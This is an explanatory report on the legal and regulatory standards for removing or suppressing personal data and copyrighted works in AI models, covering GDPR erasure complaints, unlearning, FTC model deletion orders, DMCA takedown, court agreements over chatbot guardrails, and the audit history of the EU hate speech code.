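### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test whether suppression is enough. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person.

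The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children. ChatGPT stopped making the accusation after OpenAI connected it to web search. Noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model and that a company can't comply by hiding it from users while still processing it internally. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it no longer produces such errors.

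Deleting training data can fail to prevent false statements like ChatGPT's murder accusation against Holmen. ChatGPT seems to have invented the murders, so the training data may contain no document about them to remove. A new model trained without any page that mentions Holmen might still invent something about him. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and for a false statement that duty probably matters more than the right to erasure. A filter could satisfy the duty for ChatGPT's answers, but it would still be unclear whether the weights also have to be accurate.

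The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises OpenAI because the company provides ChatGPT to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary. The DPC said in March 2025 that it was still handling the complaint. No decision on either complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026.

### Does an individual request require retraining?

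An expert report published by the EDPB sets a high standard, although it presents its conclusions as the author's own. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak argues that a developer has to delete both the personal data in its training files and that data's influence on the model. He concludes that deleting the model and retraining it without the data implements the right to erasure effectively. For developers that can't afford to retrain, he considers exact methods such as SISA the most promising. He ranks approximate unlearning lower because it "lacks strong guarantees", and he considers methods that only limit a generative model's output even less mature.

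Kota, in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* (2026), describes what companies do instead. Their privacy teams delete the person's data wherever they store it and exclude it from all future training, but they don't retrain models that have already learned from it. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends this practice on three conditions:

- The company trained the model lawfully.
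- The request comes from a single person.
- Tests show that the model doesn't memorize or leak the data.

Under these conditions, Kota argues, one person's influence is spread so thinly over billions of weights that retraining would hardly improve that person's privacy. If any condition fails, the company should consider retraining. Kota adds that an auditor can check whether a company has excluded a record from its next training run, while unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough. But Kota admits that this position is untested in enforcement.

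Kota's position is attractive because retraining takes so much computation. In *The AI right to unlearn*, Kolpakov accepts that retraining after every request would guarantee compliance, but calls the computation required "astronomical". Kolpakov adds that experts still don't agree on what counts as successful erasure from a model.

The argument is weakest where it relies on dilution. A model can memorize a single unusual record, so the argument depends on how well the company tests for leaks, and the company usually runs those tests itself. Kota's second condition also becomes harder to meet as requests accumulate. If 10,000 people each ask for erasure, the company could tell each person that their own data makes no difference, even though the combined data might noticeably affect the model.

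Shrishak describes a compromise that would address this. The developer trains its model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the model. It deletes the source data after each request but keeps the model until enough requests have accumulated to matter, then deletes the model and trains a new one. Shrishak doesn't say how many requests would be enough, so a regulator would have to set the number or leave it to the developer.

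Waiting for the next model also delays erasure. If a developer replaces its model every six months and each time excludes the data of everyone who has asked for erasure, a person whose request arrives at a random time will wait three months on average, and longer if the old model stays in service. The GDPR normally gives companies one month to tell people what they have done about a request, with up to two more for difficult cases. A developer could meet this deadline by reporting that it has deleted the source files and added a filter, but it would still have to argue that erasure from the model itself can wait.

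Kota's argument is strongest when the model almost never reveals a private person's data and the developer already plans to replace the model soon. It is much weaker if a model keeps producing someone's home address, because Kota's third condition is then not met.

### What regulators do in practice

Regulators have so far concentrated on whether companies may train on personal data at all. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has particular influence because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Between 2021 and 2025, it dealt with companies over roughly 180 AI products and services, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

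Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed its work with companies on AI in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Much of this work takes place before a product's launch, when companies voluntarily discuss their plans and can still change them easily. The DPC reports that most of these discussions ended in recommendations. The review has chapters on the legal basis for training and on the right to object, but none on erasure.

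The DPC has also used stronger measures. In 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using personal data to train its chatbot Grok. This was the first time the DPC had used this power, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*. X then promised not to use Europeans' public posts from about three months of that year, but the DPC announced no order to retrain Grok. In 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

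On December 4, 2026, the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages and emails that their AI agents could read. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes these promises as clear commitments and says the DPC will work to ensure that the companies keep them. Keeping data out of training has the same effect as fully removing it later and takes far less work, but it doesn't help people whose data is already in a model.

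On November 17, 2026, the Belgian data protection authority announced a decision against an app that lets users create their own chatbots (*L'APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). The company behind the app had already trained its models. The authority accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations without consent, because users could reasonably expect this and the company had safeguards in place. But the company had also trained on sensitive information, such as details of users' health or sexual orientation, without the explicit consent that the GDPR requires.

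The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to make its use of sensitive data lawful and explain that use properly to users. After that, the company must pay €1,000 per violation for each day of delay, or €2,000 a day in total. The authority found that the company had trained unlawfully, so Kota's first condition wasn't met, but the announced remedy concerns the company's future conduct, and the announcement doesn't mention deleting or retraining any model. If the company ignored the order for a year after the deadline, it would owe €730,000, which might be less than the cost of retraining a large model.

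In 2025, 32 European authorities jointly reviewed how organizations handle erasure requests, and 764 organizations answered their questions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*. The authorities found good practices at many organizations and problems at some. They also issued recommendations on how to implement the right to erasure, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC welcomes publication of EDPB CEF implementation report* (2026). The review covered many kinds of organizations, so it is only weak evidence about AI developers.

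### Would the Digital Omnibus change the duty?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One change would confirm that companies can use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, if their interests outweigh those of the people the data describes.

This was still a proposal in late November 2026, when 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed it in a survey (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, warned that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (The Irish Times, 2026, *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*).

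The Commission's original text leaves Article 17 unchanged, so the duty to erase would remain. It would also give people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI under the new rule. At present, a person usually has to give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can override the objection if its own reasons are strong enough. Because a successful objection is a ground for erasure, developers would probably receive more erasure requests that they can't refuse.

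Another provision deals with sensitive data that ends up in a training set or a model despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data as long as it effectively prevented the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other parties.

This would make suppression a lawful substitute for removal, but only for sensitive data and only when removal is too burdensome. Developers would probably rely on the exception often, because retraining a large model is expensive. The text sets no standard for how effective the protection has to be, so regulators would still have to decide how much leakage to accept.

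### Deleting the whole model

In the United States, the FTC has sometimes gone much further than European regulators by ordering companies to delete whole models.

In 2021, the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos, along with any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images its stores had collected for facial recognition and any algorithms built from them.

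Under these orders, a company can't choose how far to comply. The FTC doesn't have to estimate a leak rate or compare the model with a retrained reference model, but it must make sure the company has found every copy. The company can then train a new model on lawful data, which gives the same result as the retraining Shrishak recommends.

The American and European approaches differ partly because they respond to different problems. The FTC's cases involved companies that had misused the data of many people, whereas an erasure request usually comes from one person and may concern a model that the developer trained lawfully. European authorities can also order the deletion of a model, according to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, if the developer trained it unlawfully and a milder measure, such as erasing part of the dataset, won't work. The order must be proportionate, so the authority has to consider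 how much harm deletion would do.

The first FTC orders cost the companies less than they might seem to, because Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and Everalbum had closed its photo app before the settlement. No publicly known FTC order has required a company to delete a large general-purpose language model, which would cost far more to replace.

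## How have copyright disputes fixed the degree of removal?

Copyright disputes have mostly fixed the degree of removal through procedures and comparisons rather than numerical thresholds. US law sets out steps for online services to take when a copyright owner complains. The main public agreement about an AI model's outputs bars the developer from letting its guardrails become materially less effective. In 2025 a German court went further and ruled that a model's weights can contain an unlawful copy of a song, which a filter would not remove.

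### Notice and takedown

In 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added section 512 to US copyright law. Its safe harbor protects online services from damages for their users' infringements if the services meet certain conditions. To qualify, services that host users' material or link to it, as search engines do, must follow a takedown procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains the procedure step by step.

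Suppose someone posts a video of himself reading the novelist's whole book aloud. She sends the video site a notice that identifies the book and the video and states her good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The site must then act "expeditiously" to remove the video or block access to it, and it must promptly tell the uploader. The law sets no deadline in hours or days, but the Copyright Office says larger services will generally have to act faster than small ones.

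If the uploader thinks the removal was a mistake, he can send a counter-notice. The site must restore the video 10 to 14 business days later, unless the novelist reports that she has sued him. A lawful video therefore stays offline for about two weeks after its uploader objects, even if the site follows the rules.

The procedure favors removal in other ways too. Under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a site that removes a lawful video in good faith owes the uploader nothing if it follows the counter-notice procedure, but a site that ignores a valid notice loses its protection against the copyright owner. The novelist risks a perjury charge only over her statement that she may act for the owner, while the uploader risks one over his statement that he believes the removal was a mistake. He must also give his name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.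 People who send false notices owe damages only if they knew their statements were false.

To keep the safe harbor, a service must also have adopted and "reasonably implemented" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. The statute doesn't specify how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer.

The Copyright Office stresses that services never have to comply with a takedown notice. A service that refuses loses only the safe harbor, so the procedure depends on services' fear of liability.

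The legal protection for hosts would probably not cover a chatbot's answers, because it applies to material stored "at the direction of a user" and a model generates its own answers. A developer could still adopt a similar removal procedure voluntarily or agree to one in a settlement.

### How many notices are faulty?

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that services had received over six months. Most of the requests concerned Google's web search. About 31% of the sampled requests were potentially problematic. In roughly one in 25, the targeted material didn't match the copyrighted work named in the request, which would amount to about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole collection. Others identified the work or its location poorly, or targeted a use that might have been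 lawful.

Most of those requests came from companies that search for copies automatically. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, where more senders were individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions. One prolific sender accounted for much of this, but the share was still more than a third without her. The researchers judged the requests from the documents and the pages they could still see, so a court would not necessarily have rejected every request they called "potentially problematic".

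As with Google's delistings, a high removal rate doesn't prove good compliance. If a site receives 1,000 notices like those in the main sample and acts on all of them, it will remove about 40 items unrelated to the work in question. A site that checks each notice and removes 960 items may have complied better.

An AI developer would have more trouble checking a removal request than a web host, which can compare the page with the novel. A request to restrict a model may concern answers that the model hasn't yet given. If the sender names the wrong book, or claims a book that someone else owns, the mistake could affect every user who asks about that book.

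### Taking down one copy or keeping all of them down

A takedown notice covers the material it identifies. The Copyright Office explains that when a work reappears after a successful notice, it may be a different copy, which needs a new notice. Services don't have to search for other copies because the DMCA expressly states that they need not monitor for infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* notes.

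A "staydown" duty would require a service to stop new copies of a work after the first complaint, normally with a filter. The EU's 2019 copyright directive comes close to this by requiring large sharing platforms without a license to make "best efforts" to prevent new uploads of works that owners have told them about. The platforms must not block lawful uses such as parody.

Filtering uploads can leave far fewer copies online than removing them after notice. Suppose users post 50 copies of a song each day, and each copy stays online for three days before the owner finds it and the site removes it. On average, 150 copies are online at any time, even though the site honors every notice. If a filter stopped 95% of new uploads, 2.5 a day would get through, and an average of seven or eight copies would be online at any time. Even if the site then took twice as long to act on each notice, far fewer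 copies would be online than before.

For a chatbot's answers, only a duty to keep material from reappearing makes sense. A novelist can't ask for the removal of an answer that disappears when the user closes the window, and the next user may get a slightly different version. Every demand to restrict a model's answers therefore raises the problem of where to set the filter's threshold.

### Cox's thirteen strikes

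The US internet provider Cox Communications had a policy against repeat infringers but barely enforced it. The music company BMG sued Cox in 2014 over subscribers who shared songs illegally. The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) describes how the policy worked.

| Notices about a subscriber | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | Nothing |
| 2nd to 7th | A warning by email |
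| 8th and 9th | Access only to a warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the subscriber called a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the subscriber spoke to a specialized technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and for the first time possible termination |

Other settings weakened the policy further. Cox counted at most one notice per subscriber per day and limited how many it would process from any one copyright owner. It also reset each subscriber's count every six months, so someone who drew two notices a month would never get past twelve.

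Until September 2012, Cox employees restored service to every subscriber whom the company had terminated for infringement. A manager explained in an email that termination fulfilled the company's obligation and that Cox could then "start over". After Cox dropped this practice, terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Over the next two years or so, Cox issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but terminated only 21 subscribers, at least 17 of whom had paid late or used too much bandwidth. It also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent without reading them, because they contained offers to settle.

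The Fourth Circuit ruled that Cox had lost the safe harbor because it had not applied its policy "in any consistent or meaningful way". The judges accepted that internet providers need flexibility to design their policies. Stanford CIS (2018), a center for research on internet law, observed that the judges did not criticize allowing as many as thirteen strikes.

On this reasoning, a service can choose a lenient policy but must apply it. BMG could prove that Cox had not applied its policy because the lawsuit gave BMG access to Cox's emails and records. A rights holder who suspected that an AI developer was quietly ignoring its own rules would need the same kind of evidence.

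### What the Supreme Court changed

Sony and other music companies brought a similar case in 2018. Over about two years, their agent had sent Cox 163,148 notices, and Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 per work.

Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. Both sides' figures could be correct, since a warning may be enough to stop most households. The number of terminations shows how severely Cox treated its customers, while the 98% is supposed to show how well the policy worked. But the 98% figure came from Cox's own brief and excludes undetected infringement.

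The Supreme Court did not base its decision on either figure. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them joined an opinion holding that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service with no other substantial use. A company is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

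Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but warned that the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. She wrote that internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of this kind of liability, so they have little reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions, and that Cox was free to abandon its policy. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defenses and doesn't make anyone liable.

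Sotomayor's point about incentives is persuasive for internet providers. In the invented model of a developer's choices, the cheapest level of compliance is zero when there is no penalty, however likely detection is. A company may still want to keep good relations with music labels, but that is a weaker motive than avoiding a billion-dollar verdict.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the Supreme Court's decision will make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. Congress could respond by defining this liability in the statute or by making some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory.

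The ruling doesn't protect a company that infringes copyright itself. An internet provider carries its customers' files, whereas an AI developer copies works to train a model, which then generates the answers. A court therefore has to decide whether the developer or the user makes the copy when a chatbot outputs a song's lyrics.

### The agreement over Claude's guardrails

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 for using their lyrics to train Claude and reproducing them in Claude's answers. They soon asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic, until the case ended, to keep its existing guardrails and to stop using unauthorized copies of their lyrics to train future models.

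At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"*. They did so in December, and the judge made their agreement a court order on January 2, 2025 (Concord Music Group and Anthropic, *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion*, 2025).

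Anthropic must keep the guardrails it already had on its current models and products. It must also apply guardrails to the input and output text of new models and products "in a manner consistent" with the existing ones. It may improve or change the guardrails as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

The publishers can complain in writing if the guardrails don't work well enough. Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate. Anthropic must then explain in detail, in writing, when and how it will fix the problem, or clearly state that it doesn't intend to. The publishers can ask the judge to step in at any point, and the court can enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means".

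The agreement deals with each aspect of the compliance level differently.

| Aspect | Terms |
|---|---|
| Strength | No material loss of efficacy |
| Scope of complaints | All lyrics the publishers own or control, in whole or in part, and works derived from them |
| Reach | Anthropic's current and future models and products |
| Duration | Complaints until the lawsuit ends; no stated end date for keeping the guardrails |

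The agreement's scope is generous to the publishers. Their lawsuit named 500 songs, but they say they have rights in millions, and they can complain about any of them. The agreement also limits a familiar problem, in which a developer releases a new model without the old restriction. But the duty for new products covers only text, so a future product that sang lyrics aloud might fall partly outside it.

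The term on how strong the guardrails must be is much vaguer. The agreement sets no measure of efficacy, test prompts or maximum leak rate, and it doesn't record how well the guardrails worked in January 2025. It describes them only as something Anthropic "asserts" that it uses to prevent infringing outputs, so the judge made no finding that they were effective.

Suppose the guardrails let lyrics through on 1% of a certain kind of prompt when the judge signed the order, and a later version lets them through on 1.5%. The publishers could call the 50% increase material, and Anthropic could reply that the guardrails still stop 98.5% of attempts, down from 99%. To detect the difference reliably, the publishers would have to send about 7,700 prompts to each version, and the old version might no longer be available.

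A gradual decline in the guardrails would be even harder to prove. If each of five updates raised the leak rate by 10%, no single update would look important, but together they would raise it by 61%. The agreement appears to use the guardrails of January 2025 as the baseline, which would make the total increase the relevant figure. But without a measurement from that time, the publishers would have to reconstruct the baseline from Anthropic's files.

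Both sides probably had reasons to leave out a numerical limit. A limit of 1% would have given the publishers a clear test, but it might also have looked like permission to reproduce that much of their lyrics. For Anthropic, it would have made a breach measurable instead of a matter of judgment. The two sides would also have had to agree on which prompts to use and how many matching words counted as reproduction, when they already disagreed about what counted as infringement.

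The complaint procedure partly makes up for the lack of a numerical standard. A publisher that finds a leak doesn't have to prove a general decline before Anthropic must investigate. If Anthropic refuses to fix the problem, the publisher can show the judge the written refusal as specific evidence. The procedure works best for failures publishers can find themselves, such as a prompt that reliably produces a whole song.

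Under the agreement, Anthropic can tighten the guardrails as much as it likes but can't materially weaken them, even if they turn out to stop students from discussing a song. Users had no part in the negotiation, and the agreement gives them no right to complain.

### What has happened to the case since

The agreement did not settle the dispute over training. In March 2025, Judge Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. She found the request too broad and was not persuaded that the publishers would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. At this preliminary stage, the publishers therefore obtained suppression of the lyrics but not their removal.

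Both sides later asked the judge to decide the main questions without a trial. In March 2026 the publishers argued that Anthropic had copied the lyrics to 499 songs to train Claude, and that Claude then produced those lyrics, distorted versions of them and substitutes of its own. *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary by the case-tracking service PayAuthors, also reports that the publishers accuse Anthropic of adding copyright guardrails only after they sued.

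Anthropic answered in April that the training was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses without a license. It said it had long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and had later strengthened them. It also argued that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the answers in dispute. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the publishers dropped their claims about Anthropic's liability for its users' infringement the night before Anthropic filed its brief. The Supreme Court had decided Cox less than four weeks earlier, and that decision probably influenced the publishers.

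If users make the copies, as Anthropic argues, the Cox decision leaves the publishers little basis for a claim against the company over Claude's answers. If Anthropic makes them, as the publishers argue, Cox hardly matters, and each recited song could be an infringement by the company itself. Who is found to make the copies will affect how much developers are willing to spend on guardrails.

Judge Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026, but did not rule, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't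 Get An Answer'*.

Those categories also matter for the guardrails. A filter that compares answers with a list of lyrics can catch a recited verse, but it will miss a new song in the same style. Such a filter may do nearly all that copyright law requires of Claude's answers if mash-ups and substitutes are lawful, but it would fall well short if they infringe, even if it blocked every real verse.

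The publishers have also made broader claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. A federal judge in California dismissed those claims but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### A court that looked inside the weights

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich decided a similar dispute between OpenAI and GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to simple prompts.

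OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for the answers they request. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if a simple prompt can draw the lyrics out of a model, they must be present in its weights in some form, and that this counts as a copy under copyright law. German law allows people to copy works to analyze them by computer, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover lyrics a model has memorized.

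The court therefore found two kinds of infringement, one in the model's weights and one in its answers. An output filter could stop the infringement in the answers but not in the weights. To comply fully, a developer would have to license the songs or change the model so that it no longer contained them. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

GEMA proved that the lyrics were in the weights by getting ChatGPT to recite them. If a filter had blocked every recitation, GEMA would have had much less evidence of the copy. A rights holder who wants removal may therefore need access to the model without its filter. A chatbot account doesn't provide that access, but a court could order it.

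Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling. A week earlier, in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, the High Court in London ruled that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the training pictures. The evidence differed between the cases, since GEMA could show near-exact lyrics. Still, a developer could have a duty to remove a work from its weights in one country but not in another.

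### Destroying the files but keeping the model

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, ended with a different kind of complete removal. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies, and the judge noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this.

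The $1.5 billion settlement followed this division. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain a model, apply unlearning to one or meet a standard for its guardrails. It covers about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. It settles only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over infringing outputs.

Destroying files is easier to specify than suppressing lyrics, because a file either exists or doesn't. The authors got full compliance with a narrow demand, while the music publishers got partial compliance with a broader one. Which outcome is better depends on the harm. The settlement paid authors for the piracy, but an agreement like the publishers' would better protect a novelist who mainly feared that a chatbot would recite her book.

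### Changing who has to ask

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, at the end of September 2025. Users quickly filled the app with well-known film, television and game characters. At first, OpenAI expected rights holders who objected to opt out. After protests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on October 3 that the company would give rights holders more detailed control over the use of their characters, closer to an opt-in system. They could specify how a character may be used or forbid its use altogether. Altman also warned that some videos would get through when they shouldn't.

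Changing the default can matter more than improving the filter. Suppose there are 1,000 characters, and the owners of only 100 ever ask OpenAI to block them. Users can generate the other 900 under an opt-out system, but the app should block those too if it requires owners to opt in. A filter that misses one attempt in ten would then stop far more unauthorized videos than a perfect filter that covers only the 100. Small rights holders benefit most from an opt-in system, because they are the least likely to know that they otherwise have to ask.

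The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big US studios, objected that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Unlike the agreement over Claude, OpenAI's promise was unilateral, so rights holders got no court order to enforce and no guarantee that the company wouldn't change the controls again.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

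Most of the copyright chapter concerns what goes into a model. The AI Act already requires developers to have a copyright policy and respect opt-outs. Developers that sign the chapter also promise not to get around paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites.

For outputs, developers promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing training material in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about them in the documentation. The safeguards promise applies whether the developer uses the model in its own products or supplies it to other companies. A developer that filtered only its own chatbot would struggle to argue that it had kept the promise for customers who use the model through its API.

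Developers must also name a contact person for rights holders and accept electronic complaints. They promise to handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. This resembles the procedure in the publishers' agreement with Anthropic, but the code doesn't require a developer to say when it will fix a problem or admit that it won't.

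The code sets no maximum leak rate and no standard test for the safeguards. Its term "proportionate" allows a small company to do less than a large one, but it also allows two companies of the same size to choose filters that miss very different shares of the same songs.

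## What happened when regulators and platforms agreed on targets?

Some agreements between regulators and social media companies set numerical targets of a kind that the EU's AI code of practice lacks. Most of these targets limit how long a company may take to review a complaint, not how much illegal material it may leave online. Companies have usually met them, but their removal rates have varied widely.

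### Test notices under the EU hate speech code

On May 31, 2016, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, presented the voluntary *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. In it, the companies promised to have clear procedures for reviewing reports, to review most reports within 24 hours and to remove whatever was illegal. The code set no target for the share of reported posts they should remove.

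The Commission checked compliance roughly once a year, in test rounds lasting about six weeks. Michalon (2025) describes the procedure in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*. Outside groups, mostly charities, looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users. If the company ignored a report, the group tried again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organizations the platform recognizes as experienced reporters. The groups recorded each response and sent their data to the Commission. In the first round, 12 groups sent 600 notices, according to the European Commission (2016). By 2022, 36 organizations were sending more than 3,600 notices.

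| Test round | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, all companies | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| Spring 2017 | 51.4% | 59.1% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| Late 2017 | 81.7% | 70% | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| Late 2018 | 88.9% | 71.7% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| Late 2019 | 90.4% | 71% | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
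| Spring 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

The last four columns show the share of reported posts that companies removed. The overall rate more than doubled between the first two rounds. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017) presents this as progress under the code. The code probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and Germany was pressing Facebook, YouTube and Twitter over hate speech at the same time. Wahl notes in *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive* that the companies were removing 70% of reported posts by the third round.

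The review target gave little protection against declining performance. Between late 2019 and spring 2022, the share of reports reviewed within a day fell by 26 percentage points, but every company still met the target because the code required only a majority. Twitter reviewed 54.3% within a day, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). A rule against material decline, like the one in the music publishers' agreement with Anthropic, would have given the Commission grounds to object.

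### Which posts stayed online

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019) called an average removal rate of 72% satisfactory, because some reported posts might be lawful. Companies could tell the Commission which reports they disagreed with. In 2022 Facebook removed 69.1% of reported posts and disputed 15.5%. If it left up everything it disputed, about 15% of the reported posts stayed online even though Facebook had not disputed the reports. The same calculation gives about 25% for Instagram and 7% for YouTube. These undisputed posts are better evidence of a shortfall than the overall removal rate.

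The later decline in removals was concentrated in the most serious category. In late 2018, companies removed 85.5% of posts calling for murder or violence against a group. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) reported a rate of 69%, and the rate was 69.6% a year later. For posts that used defamatory words or pictures, the rate barely changed, from 58.5% in 2018 to 59.1% in 2022. If companies had simply become more careful about free speech, removals in the milder category should have fallen at least as much.

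The mix of reports may explain some of these changes. One Lithuanian group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices in the late 2019 round, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020). The Commission warns that its figures are not statistically representative.

Results also depended on who reported a post and where. In late 2018, the removal rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for reports through the trusted channel than for those from ordinary users, and by 2022 the gap was 25.4 points. In a separate test that Michalon describes, platforms assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of those from Romania. An ordinary user in Romania could therefore get much lower compliance than the European average suggests.

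### Did the companies know about the tests?

The Commission told companies roughly when each round would take place, but not the exact dates. Several groups told Michalon that companies could also recognize a test from unusual patterns of reports. One participant said that at the companies' European headquarters, "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a round.

To check whether this mattered, some of the groups ran their own unannounced tests. With few exceptions, companies removed a smaller share of reported posts within 24 hours than in the official rounds. A later project tested five platforms continuously in 2023 and 2024, using 1,700 to 7,200 cases for each, and found that most companies fell well short of what they had promised.

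A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew about the official tests but doubted this changed their behavior. The groups want stricter moderation, and they ran their tests in different months with different posts, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, several separate projects found a difference in the same direction. Someone auditing a chatbot's guardrails would have good reason to send prompts from ordinary accounts at unannounced times.

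### What the 2025 revision changed

On January 20, 2025, the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms (European Commission, *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +*, 2025). The main target is still that companies must review at least half of the test reports within 24 hours.

Signing now has more serious consequences. Seven of the twelve signatories run services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and independent auditors must check every year whether these companies keep their promises. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark for judging whether they have done enough to reduce risks under the DSA. If a company systematically falls short, the authorities can encourage it to take further measures, according to *Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, a page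 from BIPT, Belgium's telecommunications regulator.

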